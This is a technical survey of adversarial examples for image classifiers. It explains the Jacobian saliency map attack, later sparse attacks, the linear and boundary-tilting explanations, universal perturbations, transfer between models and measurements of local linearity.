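Only input 1 passes the test on its own, but the best pair is inputs 1 and 3, even though raising input 3 alone would lower the target's output. The score is a heuristic, not a linear prediction of the attacker's progress. Under a linear model, raising inputs 1 and 2 would increase the target's output relative to the sum of the others by 1.3 − 0.1 = 1.2 per unit, the same as raising inputs 1 and 3, but the pair 1 and 2 scores zero.

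### The loop

1. Compute the Jacobian at the current image.
2. Score every pair of pixels still available.
3. Set both pixels of the best pair to the maximum value, 1, and remove them from the search.
4. Stop if the network now assigns class t, if the number of changed pixels has reached its limit, or if no pixels remain. Otherwise return to the first step.

The attack changes each pixel at most once and never reverses a change. Papernot and colleagues call it a "best-first heuristic search without backtracking". They also tried smaller increments, but the attack then changed more pixels.

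The pair search requires a lot of computation for large images. An MNIST digit has 306,936 pairs of pixels, and a CIFAR-10 image has about 4.7 million pairs of input values. Inception v3 takes 268,203 input values, which makes about 36 billion pairs at every step. Carlini and Wagner considered this infeasible and recorded JSMA as failing on every ImageNet image. Scoring inputs one at a time avoids the pair search, but it sharply reduced the success rate.

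### Results on handwritten digits

Papernot and colleagues tested the attack on a LeNet, a small convolutional network, using 30,000 MNIST digits. They tried to make the network misclassify each digit as each of the nine other classes, which took 270,000 attempts, and allowed changes to at most 14.5% of the pixels, or 112 pixels in 56 steps. The attack succeeded in 97.10% of attempts. Successful attempts changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, or 32 out of 784, and each took less than a second. When the attack lowered pixel values instead of raising them, it succeeded in only 64.7% of attempts.

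These changes are visible because they turn scattered pixels fully white, so Papernot and colleagues asked people recruited online to read the digits. The participants correctly read 95% of the unaltered digits, about 90% of those with up to 14.29% of their pixels changed, and 71% of those with more.

The success rate also depends on the network. In *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks* (2020), Combey, Loison and colleagues ran JSMA on a LeNet with 99.49% test accuracy and succeeded 87% of the time. On a second, slightly less accurate LeNet, the success rate was 96.7%, close to the original figure.

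### Logits or probabilities

The attacker can take the derivatives from the logits or from the softmax probabilities, and the score behaves very differently in the two cases. Probabilities add up to 1, so their derivatives add up to 0 and b_i = −a_i. The score then reduces to a_i² when a_i is positive and zero otherwise. A pair scores (a_p + a_q)², so the best pair is the two inputs with the largest target derivatives. With the target derivatives in the example above, the best pair would be inputs 1 and 2, with a score of 1.69.

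JSMA with probabilities doesn't need to search pairs of inputs, although Carlini and Wagner recorded it as failing on ImageNet too. It doesn't need the full Jacobian either. The derivative of p_t is p_t times the derivative of ln p_t, so ranking inputs by a_i gives the same order as ranking them by the input gradient of the targeted cross-entropy, which takes one backward pass. This version is therefore close to repeating the best ℓ1 step, with two inputs at a time instead of one.

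Papernot and colleagues used the logits because the softmax produced extreme derivatives and the logits gave better results. Logits don't add up to a constant, so the two conditions in the score are separate requirements. The drawback of using logits is that the sum b_i counts every class equally, however unlikely. In Carlini and Wagner's example, a pixel that would raise the target's logit by 10 and the least likely class's logit by 15 scores zero, even if the unlikely class would still have almost no probability after the change.

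The map can also make the opposite error and give a positive score to a pixel that makes the target less likely. Suppose the target has probability 0.1 and its main rival 0.9, and raising a pixel increases their logits at rates of 1 and 3 while decreasing the logit of a class with near-zero probability at a rate of 5. The derivatives of the non-target logits sum to −2, so the pixel gets a score of 2. But ln p_t changes at a rate of 1 − (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 3) = −1.8.

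Combey and colleagues fixed this by weighting each rival class's derivative by that class's predicted probability. Their Taylor JSMA also multiplies each derivative by 1 − x_i, which is how much the pixel can still increase. The original score ignores this factor, so it gives a pixel at 0.95 the same score as a pixel at 0 if their derivatives match. On MNIST test digits, the weighting raised the success rate from 87.34% to 96.98%, and adding the 1 − x_i factor raised it to 98.68%. The average number of changed pixels fell from 44.6 to 38.1 and then to 35.5.

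Experiments have given conflicting results on whether logits or probabilities work better in the unmodified attack. For random target classes, Carlini and Wagner needed an average of 56 changes with logits and 45 with probabilities on MNIST, but 58 with logits and 110 with probabilities on CIFAR-10. Wiyatno and Xu (2018), in *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack*, counted only the easiest target for each image and needed about three times as many changes with logits as with probabilities on both datasets. Probabilities are also vulnerable to defensive distillation, a defence that can make them almost flat.

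### Dropping the target and the direction

Wiyatno and Xu also proposed two variants that leave fewer choices to the attacker. Non-targeted JSMA lowers the output of the correct class and stops when the model predicts any wrong label. Maximal JSMA scores every pair of pixels for every class at each step, and raises or lowers the pixels, whichever scores best.

The extra freedom did not consistently reduce the number of inputs changed. In one comparison, the attacks used probabilities and were run on networks trained to reproduce another network's outputs. On MNIST, the targeted attack changed 17.9 inputs, the non-targeted one 18.8 and the maximal one 14.1. On CIFAR-10, the numbers were 15.5, 18.6 and 19.1. A greedy search can find a worse solution when it has more moves to choose from. The targeted attack also had an advantage because its figures count only the best of nine possible targets.

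Wiyatno and Xu then changed pixel values in steps of 0.1 and capped each pixel's total change at 0.5. On MNIST, the number of pixels changed by maximal JSMA rose from 14.9 to 31.5, but the Euclidean length of the change fell from 3.04 to 1.71. The cap probably explains much of the higher count, since about twice as many pixels are needed for the same effect when each can change only half as much.

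### Later sparse attacks

Finding the smallest number of changes that fools a network is NP-hard, as Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024) note in *σ-zero*, so every practical method is an approximation. JSMA starts with no changed pixels and adds them, whereas Carlini and Wagner's ℓ0 attack starts with every pixel free to change and narrows the set. It runs their ℓ2 attack, estimates each pixel's contribution by multiplying its change by its derivative at the altered image, and freezes the pixel that contributes least. It repeats this until the ℓ2 attack fails. For random targets it needed 16 changes on MNIST and 13 on CIFAR-10, a third or less of what JSMA needed. But it is slow. Combey and colleagues took about an hour and a half to make nine adversarial versions of a CIFAR-10 image with it, compared with 100 seconds with their own variants of JSMA.

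The σ-zero attack makes the count differentiable. It replaces the number of changed values with

Σ_i δ_i² / (δ_i² + σ), where σ = 0.001.

A change of 0.1 counts as 0.91 and a change of 0.01 as 0.09, so gradient descent can reduce the total gradually. After each step, the algorithm sets every change below a threshold to zero, and it raises the threshold while the image still fools the network. Cinà and colleagues compared the algorithm with 11 other sparse attacks on 18 models and found that it succeeded more often with fewer changes. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2025) applies a similar smoothing to whole pixels and to groups of pixels.

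*Sparse-PGD* (2024) adapts projected gradient descent to attacks that can change only a fixed number of pixels. The attack represents the choice of pixels as a continuous mask and takes gradient steps on the mask and the pixel values. The paper also proposes sparse-AutoAttack, which combines two versions of Sparse-PGD with Sparse-RS, a random search that swaps pixels without using gradients and keeps a swap only if it improves the attack.

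*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) introduces Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS), which combines the two approaches. GRS swaps changed pixels for unchanged ones, favours swaps predicted to help, based on the gradient, and keeps a swap only if the loss improves. The table shows robust accuracy, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. The Sparse-PGD results are for the better of its two versions.

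| Network | Pixels allowed | GreedyPixel | σ-zero | Sparse-PGD | Sparse-RS | Sparse-AutoAttack | GRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 10 | 36.8 | 3.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10, trained for ℓ∞ robustness | 20 | 49.3 | 23.3 | 9.4 | 7.2 | 6.3 | 4.6 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against Sparse-PGD | 20 | 83.3 | 85.8 | 80.5 | 61.4 | 61.3 | 58.0 |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 50 | 42.2 | 5.7 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
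| ImageNet, trained for ℓ∞ robustness | 50 | 58.6 | 37.2 | 30.5 | 40.3 | 28.4 | 26.4 |

In 17 of 18 such settings, GRS was stronger than sparse-AutoAttack or within one point of it, while using less than half of the ensemble's maximum computation. The comparison is somewhat unfair to σ-zero, which minimises the number of changed colour values rather than the number of changed pixels.

Neither this comparison nor Cinà and colleagues' includes JSMA, so its current standing has to be inferred. In 2016, JSMA needed several times as many changes as Carlini and Wagner's attack, and its pair search is impractical on ImageNet, which newer attacks can handle. The most similar attack in the table is GreedyPixel, which also sets pixels greedily in order of gradient saliency. GreedyPixel performs poorly, but it computes that order only once, at the original image, so JSMA might do better.

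### A derivative stretched across the whole pixel range

JSMA uses derivatives, which describe infinitesimal changes, to choose which pixels to turn from black to white. Turning 32 pixels from 0 to 1 gives a change of Euclidean length 5.7, more than three times the average of 1.76 that Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack needed on MNIST for random targets. Papernot and colleagues reported how often the attack succeeded but did not report how closely the effect of each step matched its linear prediction.

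The attack can succeed even when those predictions are badly wrong. Papernot and colleagues illustrate their method with a tiny network trained to compute the logical AND of two inputs. With the first input at 1, raising the second from 0.37 to 0.43 raises the output from 0.11 to 0.95, an average slope of 14. Extending that slope from 0.37 to 1 would predict a rise of almost 9 in an output that cannot exceed 1, though the slope still gives the right direction. JSMA works only if the direction is right for enough of the pixels it picks, and it recomputes the Jacobian after every pair. Its success is therefore much better evidence that outputs keep moving in the same direction than that they change linearly.

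*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* measures the error directly. Let m be the margin, the correct class's logit minus the largest other logit, and let v be the change to one pixel with C colour channels. If g_i is the gradient of m at that pixel, and λ_i bounds how fast this gradient can change as the pixel moves, then

|Δm − g_i · v| ≤ λ_i C / 2.

The bound does not shrink with the step, because the pixel moves across its full range. The margin is guaranteed to fall only if the predicted drop is larger than the bound. Since λ_i is hard to know, the paper compares predicted and actual changes in the margin for images partway through a search. Their correlation was between 0.10 and 0.28 on nine robust CIFAR-10 models, −0.09 on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and −0.21 on an ordinary ImageNet network. On one robust ImageNet network, changing the 0.1% of pixels with the largest predicted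 drops should have lowered the margin by 0.074 on average, but it raised the margin by 0.020.

These measurements probably make the gradient look worse than it would during a typical JSMA run, because they come from images that had already survived nearly 1,000 attack steps, and none are from MNIST.

The sign of the gradient was more reliable than its size. A pixel with three colour channels has eight extreme settings, and the one given by the signs was the best in 26% to 36% of cases on the robust CIFAR-10 models, compared with 12.5% by chance. Predictions were also more accurate for restoring a changed pixel than for changing a new one. On four robust ImageNet models, the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.63 to 0.65 for restoring pixels and 0.06 to 0.12 for changing them. Carlini and Wagner's ℓ0 attack uses the same kind of estimate to choose which pixel to freeze,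 which may partly explain its advantage over JSMA. But on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the correlation for restoring pixels was only 0.14.

The separate effects of changing one pixel and restoring another did nearly add up. Their sum had a correlation of at least 0.95 with the effect of doing both, on every model. This supports JSMA's scoring of a pair of pixels by adding their derivatives, but not its extrapolation of each derivative across the pixel's range. GRS avoids relying on bad extrapolations by testing every swap. When it accepted every swap untested, much as JSMA keeps every change, robust accuracy was 9 to 29 percentage points higher.

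## The linear explanation, premise by premise

The argument by which Goodfellow and colleagues traced adversarial examples to linear behaviour has four steps.

1. In a linear model with many inputs, a tiny change to each input can add up to a large change in the output.
2. Designers build deep networks to behave almost linearly, so the same kind of change harms them.
3. Adversarial examples therefore fill broad regions of the input space, not rare pockets.
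4. Networks trained on the same task learn similar weights, so a change that fools one network often fools another.

### How small changes add up

Suppose a linear score w·x has n inputs, and let m be the average absolute size of the weights. A sign step of size ε changes the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, or εmn, which grows with n. For an ImageNet image with n = 150,528 and m = 0.01, a sign step of one gray level (ε = 1/255) moves the score by about 5.9. If the signs are random instead, most of the contributions cancel. The typical movement is then εm√n, or about 0.015, if all the weights have the same size. The sign step moves the score about 388 times as far, although both changes move every input by one gray level.

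Goodfellow and colleagues compare this to "accidental steganography". A linear model responds to whatever signal lines up with its weights, even if other signals in the image are much stronger.

The arithmetic is correct, but a shift of 5.9 changes the label only if the clean score was less than 5.9 from the decision threshold. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that the clean score w·x is also a sum over n inputs. If the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution as the image gets larger, the clean score also grows in proportion to n, so the ratio of the shift to the clean score stays constant.

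Tanay and Griffin tested this by enlarging MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, which multiplies the number of inputs, n, by 51. On each version they trained a linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that finds the flat boundary with the widest margin between two classes. Both SVMs misclassified 2.7% of the digits. Making the SVMs misclassify 99% took changes with a Euclidean length of 4.6 on the small digits and 31 on the large ones. The change needed per pixel was almost the same despite the extra inputs, at about 42 gray levels on the small digits and 40 on the large ones.

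They also constructed a linear problem with 10,000 inputs and no adversarial examples. The left half of every image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear SVM learned weights near zero on the left and near 1 on the right. Changing each of the 5,000 pixels on the right by one gray level moves the score by about 20, but the two classes' scores are 5,000 apart. To reach the boundary, an attacker has to turn the right half mid-gray, and a person would also place that image halfway between the classes. So whether a linear model has adversarial examples also depends on the direction of its weights, contrary to Goodfellow and colleagues' claim that linear behaviour in many dimensions is sufficient.

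### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin's own explanation starts from the fact that real images vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. A boundary can separate two classes well and still tilt so far that it runs close to the images. Ordinary test images don't reveal the problem because they vary little in the direction of the tilt, but an attacker can move an image in that direction.

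For a linear classifier, they measure the boundary's tilt as the angle between the classifier's weight vector and the line joining the average images of the two classes. If the boundary passes midway between the averages, the distance from each average to the boundary is proportional to the cosine of this angle. Increasing the angle from 9 to 81 degrees cuts the distance to about a sixth. In their example, the variance of the data is a million times smaller along the direction of tilt than across it, and the same increase changes the classifier's label for only 0.2% of the data.

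A classifier may tilt to fit a few awkward training images. Tanay and Griffin varied the strength of the SVM's regularisation, the penalty that discourages it from fitting every training image exactly. On the 3s and 7s, the angle was about 4 degrees with strong regularisation and 83 degrees with weak. In the black-and-white problem, they replaced 5% of the images with pure noise. An SVM forced to classify every training image correctly then tilted by 87 degrees, and changes too faint to see could fool it. These changes looked like random noise, as they do for deep networks on ImageNet. But for a well-regularised linear model on MNIST, the change that fools it is visible and looks like the average 3 minus the average 7.

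Tanay and Griffin suspect that a nonlinear version of the same overfitting occurs in deep networks, but they tested only linear models. Boundary tilting is compatible with the claim that networks are nearly linear, since a tilted boundary can be flat, but it adds a condition that the εmn argument leaves out.

### Does vulnerability grow with image size?

In real networks, the average weight size m depends on the number of inputs d. Before training, designers usually draw each weight at random with a variance inversely proportional to d, so that the output stays about the same size as d changes. A typical weight then shrinks like 1/√d, and the effect of a sign step grows like √d instead of d. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues made this correction in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018). ImageNet images have 49 times as many input values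 as CIFAR-10 images, so the effect should be 49 times as large under the original argument and 7 times as large under the corrected one.

The correction also answers Tanay and Griffin's objection, at least for untrained networks. With random weights, the contributions to the clean output mostly cancel and its size stays constant as d grows, so the effect of the attack grows relative to it. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that the ℓ1 norm of the input gradient follows the √d law in fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks at the start of training, almost regardless of architecture. This norm gives the effect of a sign step only as far as the linear prediction holds. The proof doesn't cover residual networks, in which shortcuts carry signals past some layers.

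To test whether the law still holds after training, they enlarged CIFAR-10 images to sizes up to 256 × 256 pixels by copying neighbouring pixels, and trained a convolutional network at each size. As the images got larger, the gradient norm still grew like √d and the networks became more vulnerable, while accuracy on unperturbed images stayed the same. Training on PGD examples weakened the effect and eventually removed it.

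This seems to contradict the experiment with enlarged digits, but the results probably differ because the two kinds of model get their weights in different ways. Suppose two pixels are always identical in the training images. Only the sum of their weights then affects the output, so fitting the data does not remove a random difference between them. An attacker can exploit that difference by brightening one pixel and darkening the other. Regularisation in an SVM removes such differences because they make the weights larger without improving the fit. In Tanay and Griffin's terms, the network starts out tilted along directions in which the data do not vary.

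Copied pixels add no information, but real high-resolution photographs contain finer detail. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, therefore started with large images of seeds, food and AI-generated scenes and shrank them to four sizes between 64 × 64 and 400 × 400. They trained 192 networks using four architectures, with or without various defences, and measured the mean squared change needed to fool each network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. For the most robust network at each size, this measure fell from the smallest images to the largest by about 6-fold for food, 15-fold for seeds and more than 20-fold for generated images.

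The √d law predicts a 39-fold fall. Among ordinary ResNet-50 networks, the fall was about 8-fold for food images and 130-fold for generated images, so the law correctly predicts the direction of the change but not its size. The number of inputs also can't be the only cause. One of the four architectures, based on the image encoder CLIP, first resizes every image to 224 × 224, so the encoder always receives the same number of values. Its required change on food images still fell more than 6-fold without any defence. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether geometry, the data or the networks' architecture is responsible.

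### Are deep networks linear enough?

Goodfellow and colleagues point out that designers deliberately make networks nearly linear so that they are easier to train. ReLU and maxout units are piecewise linear, and designers tune sigmoid networks so that most units operate in the nearly linear middle of the S-curve. A perturbation calculated for a linear model should therefore also work on a deep network, and the high error rates under FGSM show that it often does.

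But a successful step shows only that the loss rose, not that it rose linearly. FGSM can even succeed against a model chosen for being nonlinear. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a shallow radial basis function (RBF) network, which compares the image with a stored template μ for each class:

p(y = 1 | x) = exp((x − μ)ᵀ β (x − μ)).

The matrix β makes the exponent negative away from the template μ, so the output is high only near μ. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, FGSM still made this network misclassify 55.4% of the digits.

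As more direct evidence, they took a handwritten 4, moved it by varying amounts ε along the sign of the gradient, and plotted a maxout network's ten logits. The curves were "conspicuously piecewise linear", and the wrong labels persisted over a wide range of ε. But a maxout network is piecewise linear by construction, so its logits had to follow straight segments. The linear explanation depends on how far the first segment extends from the original image, which a plot for one digit and one network can't establish in general.

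Simon-Gabriel and colleagues provide better evidence, but only for very small changes. They trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with several kinds of gradient penalty and adversarial training, then attacked them with PGD at a budget of about 1.3 gray levels, a sixth of the 8 used in the standard test. The average size of a network's input gradient almost completely determined its vulnerability, regardless of training method. One-step and many-step adversarial training also gave nearly the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability. We would expect both results if the linear term dominates.

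The RBF network supports a different part of the linear explanation. Its average confidence was 60.6% on unaltered digits but 1.2% on the altered digits it got wrong, while a maxout network averaged 97.6% on the altered digits it got wrong. A linear score keeps rising as the input moves further in the same direction, even where there are no training images, whereas an RBF output falls. Goodfellow and colleagues found the same contrast when they gave random noise to models trained on MNIST. The maxout network assigned a digit with more than 50% confidence in 98.35% of cases, softmax regression (a linear model) did so in 59.8%, and the RBF network never did. These results explain why networks are so confident when they are wrong, but they are weaker evidence about why small changes cause errors, since the RBF network still misclassified more than half of the altered digits.

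Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that a network's resistance to adversarial changes trades off against how easy it is to train. They tried deeper networks with RBF and other quadratic units, but every one that was nonlinear enough to resist the attack had a high error rate on its training images.

### Broad regions and universal perturbations

If the loss is nearly linear around an image, the effect of a change δ depends only on g·δ, its dot product with the gradient. Every change with a large enough dot product fools the network, so the adversarial examples are all the points on the far side of a flat boundary. Random noise rarely crosses this boundary because a random direction in d dimensions is almost at right angles to the gradient, with only about 1/√d of its length pointing along it. For an ImageNet image, random noise has to be about 388 times as long as the best change to cross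 the boundary. A flat boundary is therefore enough to explain why random noise fails, which Szegedy and colleagues had taken as a sign that adversarial examples lie in rare pockets.

The logit plot supports the idea of broad regions, but only with evidence along one line from one image. Universal perturbations, single changes that fool a network on most images, support it across many images. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, built them as follows.

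1. Start with v = 0 and a set of training images.
2. Take the next image x. If x + v has the same label as x, use DeepFool to find the smallest extra change that alters the label, and add it to v.
3. If v now exceeds the size limit, project it back to the nearest allowed change.
4. Go through the images repeatedly until v fools the network on the desired share of them.

They computed the universal perturbation from 10,000 images, changing each pixel by at most 10 gray levels. On 50,000 other images, it changed the predicted label for between 77.8% and 93.7%, depending on the network. On CaffeNet, it changed 85% of labels, while random noise of the same Euclidean length changed 10%.

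For this to work, the directions that fool different images must have something in common. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues collected the smallest adversarial change for each of many images, scaled the changes to equal length and computed the singular values of the resulting matrix. The singular values dropped quickly, so most of the changes lie close to a space with relatively few dimensions. A random vector from the span of the first 100 singular vectors fooled CaffeNet on 38% of new images.

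The labels given to perturbed images also fit the linear explanation. In a linear classifier, adding v shifts the logits by the same amounts for every image, so the same few classes should gain each time. As expected, universal perturbations pushed most images into a small number of dominant labels. But a single network can have several universal perturbations nearly at right angles to one another, so more than one direction can fool it.

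### Singular vectors or shared curvature?

Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, derived universal perturbations from derivatives alone. Let J_i(x) be the Jacobian of hidden layer i at image x, so that a small change v alters that layer's output by approximately J_i(x)v. They looked for the v that

maximises Σ_x ‖J_i(x)v‖_q^q, with ‖v‖_∞ = 10 gray levels.

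Stacking the Jacobians of all the images into one tall matrix makes this a search for the matrix's leading singular vector, generalised to norms other than ℓ2. If there is only one image and the "layer" is the loss itself, the answer is the FGSM step. For 64 images and an early layer of the network VGG-19, the stacked matrix would take up about 30 terabytes, so Khrulkov and Oseledets used a version of the power method that doesn't require building it.

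With 64 images, the method fooled VGG-19 on 60% of the validation images, VGG-16 on 52% and ResNet50 on 44%. The 2016 algorithm reached only about 20% when the researchers ran it on 128 images. Derivatives at a few dozen unchanged images can therefore be used to find a direction that is harmful for tens of thousands of others. But the best perturbations came from layers near the input, where the image has passed through few nonlinear steps, so the result is weaker evidence about the linearity of the whole network. Larger singular values also didn't reliably lead to more fooled images. Among four layers of VGG-16, the largest value was more than five times the smallest, but the perturbations from those two layers fooled the network at almost the same rate.

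*Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017) offers a rival explanation, which attributes universal perturbations mainly to the curvature of decision boundaries. It first considers flat boundaries. Suppose that every image is at distance 1 from its boundary and that all the shortest paths to the boundaries lie in a space of m dimensions. Then some perturbation of length at most 5√(em), where e ≈ 2.718, changes the label for at least 80% of images when added or subtracted. This bound is 82 for m = 100 and 261 for m = 1,000. In deep networks, m is typically larger than the number of classes, which is 1,000 for ImageNet. From the figures in the 2016 paper, the actual universal perturbation was only about 40 times as long as the smallest change that alters the label of a typical image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues concluded that flat boundaries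 can't fully explain the universal perturbation. This is a weak reason to reject flatness, because the bound is only an upper limit and doesn't rule out much shorter perturbations.

Their theorem for curved boundaries is more informative. An image that moves at right angles to the shortest path never reaches a flat boundary. If the boundary bends around the image in a circle whose radius is 100 times the distance to it, the image crosses after moving about 14 times that distance. The theorem assumes a shared m-dimensional space in which the boundary bends towards most images with curvature at least κ, and guarantees a universal perturbation of length roughly 1/(κ√m) + 1/√κ. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report that deep networks have such shared directions of curvature. According to a later review, *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), universal perturbations lie mostly along these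 directions. The review also notes that a curved boundary is not in general easier to reach than a flat one, because that depends on the distance to the boundary.

By contrast, *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) describes decision boundaries as largely linear and finds that its universal perturbations align with the FGSM steps for individual images. In adversarially trained models, the FGSM steps for different images no longer share a direction.

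The two explanations can both be right, because the same directions may have large gradients and strong curvature. The linear term grows in proportion to the perturbation's length and the curvature term in proportion to its square, so curvature has much more influence on a universal perturbation than on a perturbation 40 times shorter. Evidence that curvature helps universal perturbations is therefore not evidence that it causes ordinary adversarial examples.

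### Transfer between models

Goodfellow and colleagues also used linearity to explain why adversarial examples transfer between models. They proposed that networks trained on the same task all resemble a linear classifier trained on the same data. Such a classifier learns similar weights from different samples of the data, so different networks should be vulnerable in similar directions and even make the same mistakes.

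To test this, they made adversarial digits for a deep maxout network and classified them with softmax regression and the shallow RBF network. On digits that fooled the maxout network, softmax regression gave the same wrong answer 54.6% of the time, and the RBF network did so 16.0% of the time. Much of this gap arises because softmax regression makes more errors, so they also looked only at digits that both the maxout network and the model compared with it got wrong. On those digits, softmax regression matched the maxout network's answer 84.6% of the time, and the RBF network did so 54.3% of the time.

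The linear model agrees with the deep network much more often than the RBF network does, as the hypothesis predicts. But the RBF network's 54.3% agreement is also high for a supposedly nonlinear model, given that there are nine possible wrong answers. Goodfellow and colleagues found that the RBF network also matched softmax regression 53.6% of the time and inferred that it behaves partly like a linear model. The models may also agree because some digits look alike, so that any two models tend to confuse a 4 with a 9. Goodfellow and colleagues didn't report how often the models agree on ordinary mistakes, which would help to separate the two explanations. They acknowledged that their hypothesis doesn't explain all the errors that transfer.

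Transfer between networks of the same kind is stronger. Goodfellow and colleagues trained twelve maxout networks from different random starting points and averaged their predictions. This ensemble had an error rate of 91.1% on adversarial digits computed for the whole ensemble and 87.9% on digits computed for just one member. Adversarial training made transfer asymmetric. Examples computed from an ordinary network caused 19.6% errors on an adversarially trained one, while examples computed from the adversarially trained network caused 40.9% errors on the ordinary one. The adversarially trained network made slightly fewer errors, 17.9%, on FGSM examples computed from its own gradient, which suggests that this gradient no longer pointed in the most harmful direction.

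Universal perturbations transfer between ImageNet networks too, but architecture matters more than the hypothesis suggests. If every network resembled the same linear classifier, architecture should make little difference. In the 2016 experiments, fooling rates were 72% to 74% between VGG-16 and VGG-19 and between CaffeNet and the similar VGG-F, but only 39% to 64% for all other pairs. Khrulkov and Oseledets found that the perturbation from VGG-19 fooled ResNet50 on 47% of images, slightly more than ResNet50's own perturbation did. They suggest that all these networks learn to detect edges in their early layers, and that an edge-like pattern disrupts them all. Shared features of this kind could make adversarial examples transfer even if the networks were far from linear.

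## What "locally linear" means and how far it holds

The linear explanation depends on how far an input can move from an image before the network's output departs from its linear prediction. Researchers disagree about this distance. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) reports that networks are far from linear between an image and its adversarial version, while *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir, 2024) describes them as almost linear over the same kind of distance. *How Local Is Local Enough?* (Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed measurements so far and finds that the linear prediction usually fails within a fraction of one gray level. Part of the disagreement arises because "locally linear" can mean at least four things.

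### Four properties with one name

An activation region is a set of inputs that switch on the same units. Every ReLU network is exactly linear, apart from a constant, within each of its activation regions, however small they are.

A network may also stay close to its linear prediction in every direction, up to a stated distance ε and within a stated tolerance τ:

‖z(x + δ) − z(x) − Jδ‖ ≤ τ for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

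The claim is empty without both numbers, because every smooth function passes the test if ε is small enough or τ is large enough.

A linear prediction can more easily stay close to the network's output along one direction. An attacker who takes a single step moves the image along one line, so the prediction only has to hold there.

The gradient may also keep the same direction while its length changes. This happens in two-class logistic regression, so the sign step computed at x remains the best one at any distance, even though the linear prediction of how much the loss changes is inaccurate.

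A function of one variable shows how these properties come apart:

f(t) = t − 2·ReLU(t − 0.1).

Its slope at t = 0 is 1, so the linear prediction from there is f(t) ≈ t.

| t | Linear prediction | True value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 | exact |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | exact |
| 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.05 | right sign, three times the true size |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.1 | wrong sign |

The activation region around 0 ends at the kink at t = 0.1, where the slope changes from 1 to −1. To the left, the linear prediction is exact at any distance. To the right, it is exact only up to the kink, but it has the correct sign until t = 0.2. An attacker who jumps to t = 0.15 therefore succeeds in raising f, but by only a third of the predicted increase.

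A function can also stay close to a straight line and still be far from its own linear prediction. For example, g(t) = t + 0.002·sin(1000t) always stays within 0.002 of the line t. But its slope at 0 is 3, because the sine term adds 2 to the derivative there, so the linear prediction from 0 is about three times too large at t = 0.1.

### Counting activation regions

Sotoudeh and Thakur wrote an algorithm that finds every point at which a ReLU network's linear formula changes along the line between two images. If a first-layer unit's input is q at one end of the line and r at the other, and q and r have opposite signs, the unit switches on or off at a fraction −q/(r − q) of the way along. For q = −1 and r = 3, that is a quarter of the way. The algorithm finds all such points for one layer, which divide the line into pieces, then repeats the calculation for the next layer within each piece.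 On the line from a black image to a CIFAR-10 test image, it found an average of 2,583 pieces for the smallest of three convolutional networks and 14,065 for the largest. For an image of medium brightness, this is roughly 20 to 110 pieces for each gray level by which the average pixel changes.

Sotoudeh and Thakur then found that the lines between test images and their misclassified FGSM versions also crossed many activation regions. They used MNIST and CIFAR-10 and made two sets of comparisons. In one set, ordinary networks had a median of 1.36 times as many linear pieces per unit of length along the FGSM direction as along a random direction. The middle half of the ratios ran from 0.99 to 1.76, so for about a quarter of the images the FGSM direction had no more pieces per unit of length than the random one. The median ratio was 1.22 for networks trained on PGD examples and 0.98 for networks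 trained with DiffAI, a method based on provable bounds on the network's outputs.

They presented these counts as refuting the main assumption of the linear explanation, that an image and its adversarial version lie in the same linear region. But the explanation doesn't need that assumption, as they acknowledged. A line can cross a hundred boundaries with little effect if each crossing switches a single unit that hardly affects the output. Szymkowiak and colleagues cite work by Zhang and Wu, who found that the gradient changes little between neighbouring regions.

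Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore also compared the gradient at the original image with the gradient in every piece on the way to the FGSM image. The average difference, weighted by the length of each piece, was more than 250%. This is much better evidence that the linear prediction fails over an FGSM step than the region counts are. But the measure doesn't separate changes in the gradient's length from changes in its direction. A gradient that grew to three and a half times its original length without changing direction would also differ by 250%, and FGSM would still have taken the best possible step.

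### Predicting the smallest successful step

Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2017), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples*, tested the linear prediction along one direction, at the distance where the label changes. Their attacker moves along the loss gradient g, scaled to unit length. To first order, the logits then change at the rates v = Jg/‖g‖₂ per unit of distance. A class j that gains on the top class c overtakes it after a distance of

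ε_j = (z_c − z_j) / (v_j − v_c).

The smallest of these distances is the predicted length of the step that fools the network. If the top class leads by 2 and a rival class gains on it at a rate of 10 per unit of distance, the rival overtakes it at a distance of 0.2. DeepFool's distance has the same numerator, the top class's lead, but assumes the attacker moves in the best direction for reaching that class.

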